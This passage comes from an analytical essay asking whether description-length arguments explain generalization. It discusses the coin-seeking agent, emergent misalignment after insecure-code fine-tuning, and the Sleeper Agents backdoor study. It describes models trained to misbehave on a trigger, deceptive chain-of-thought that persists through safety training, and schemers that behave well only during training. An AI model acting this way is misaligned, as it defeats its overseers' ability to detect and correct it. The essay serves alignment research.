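In 2023, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to go right instead of going to the coin. People often cite it as a case where training favored the simpler goal. This is plausible, but nobody measured the description length of either goal in the network. Long before it learns to recognize a coin, an exploring agent may also discover that moving right leads to reward.

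The remedy, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the levels, is a better test of how training compares with an ideal simplicity prior. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand edge in just one of 100,000 training levels. The rule "go right, except in level 4,812" needs about 17 bits to name the exception. With my made-up lengths of 40 bits for "go right" and 50 bits for "go to the coin", the rule with the exception takes about 57 bits, so an ideal learner would switch to "go to the coin" after a single moved coin.

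If a rule has an exception that applies to only one level in 100,000, an agent trained by gradient descent would lose almost no reward by ignoring it, so the exception would hardly affect the agent's weights. The amount of data gradient descent needs to learn a rule depends on how often mistakes reduce reward, which the number of bits in the rule doesn't determine.

### Is it easier to misbehave everywhere?

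In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

The training data would have fit a narrower rule, such as "write insecure code but behave well otherwise". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and co-authors compared the general and narrow solutions and found, by measures of efficiency and stability, that fine-tuning reaches the general one much more easily. Neither measure is program length, but unlike K, both concern the solutions that SGD actually finds.

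A description-length argument can explain this result only if it uses the conditional length, which is the length given what the model already represents. If the model already represents harmful behavior in general, a short pointer is enough to specify it, and restricting it to finance takes extra bits. The general behavior then has the shorter description, which matches the result. Measuring length from scratch predicts the opposite, because a program that behaves harmfully in medicine, finance and everything else would be much longer than one that only gives bad financial advice.

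*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model's activations already contained a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight updates instead reduced it only to 26.6%. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

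Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made broad misalignment worse. A pointer to general harmfulness would explain this too, because a narrow rule needs more exceptions as the number of subjects grows.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule (how the size of the training steps changes over time). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and searched for runs that fit this data at least as well as others but were better aligned elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank as they asked more evaluation questions. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, so a narrow solution may exist that these schedules don't reach.

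Some of the paper's other results don't fit a simple switch to "behave harmfully". Fine-tuning models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website caused broad misalignment whether the answers were the most upvoted or the most downvoted, though the downvoted answers caused more. A short pointer to harmfulness doesn't explain why the upvoted answers had this effect. Fine-tuning may also erase some of a model's earlier safety training. The misalignment also varied across questions, and the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of that variation.

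The fine-tuning experiments show that a stored exception is hard to learn, but this doesn't imply that training will avoid schemers. "Behave well in training and differently afterwards" has a condition attached, like the narrow rule, but in Hubinger's argument a schemer works out that condition from its goal at runtime, so the weights don't have to store it. The experiments don't test a model that does this.

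### What did Sleeper Agents show?

Hubinger came to regard experiments as a better guide than theory and worked on Sleeper Agents, a project that trained language models to have a backdoor, meaning that they misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Some of the models also reasoned deceptively in a written chain of thought. Safety training then removed the deception in small models but not in large ones.

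Hubinger said this result would "empirically disprove" the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. A critic objected that the researchers had put the behavior into the model themselves, whereas in a real schemer, deceptive reasoning would arise as a means to some other goal, and training might affect it quite differently. The critic considered the result a tiny amount of evidence, outweighed by the success of instruction tuning, in which models learn to follow instructions they have never seen.

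Hubinger conceded that "empirically disprove" was perhaps too strong and that the evidence wasn't definitive, but called it by far the strongest available on whether training removes deception. The models with a chain of thought had kept reasoning deceptively during safety training, even while it rewarded aligned answers. Under adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, their reasoning became more deceptive. The critic replied that if aligned models kept their aligned reasoning while someone trained them to be mean in other situations, nobody would conclude that training can't remove aligned reasoning.

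The critic is right that the experiment doesn't show how often schemers arise, since it starts with a deceptive model and tests only whether the deception lasts. That makes it useful evidence about step four. A model with a backdoor should take more bits to describe than the same model without one, because the description must include the trigger and the second behavior. If the difference were 100 bits, and safety training amounted to drawing a new model from the universal prior, restricted to models that fit the new data, the backdoor would survive about once in 10^30 runs. In the large models it survived routinely, so the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting model.
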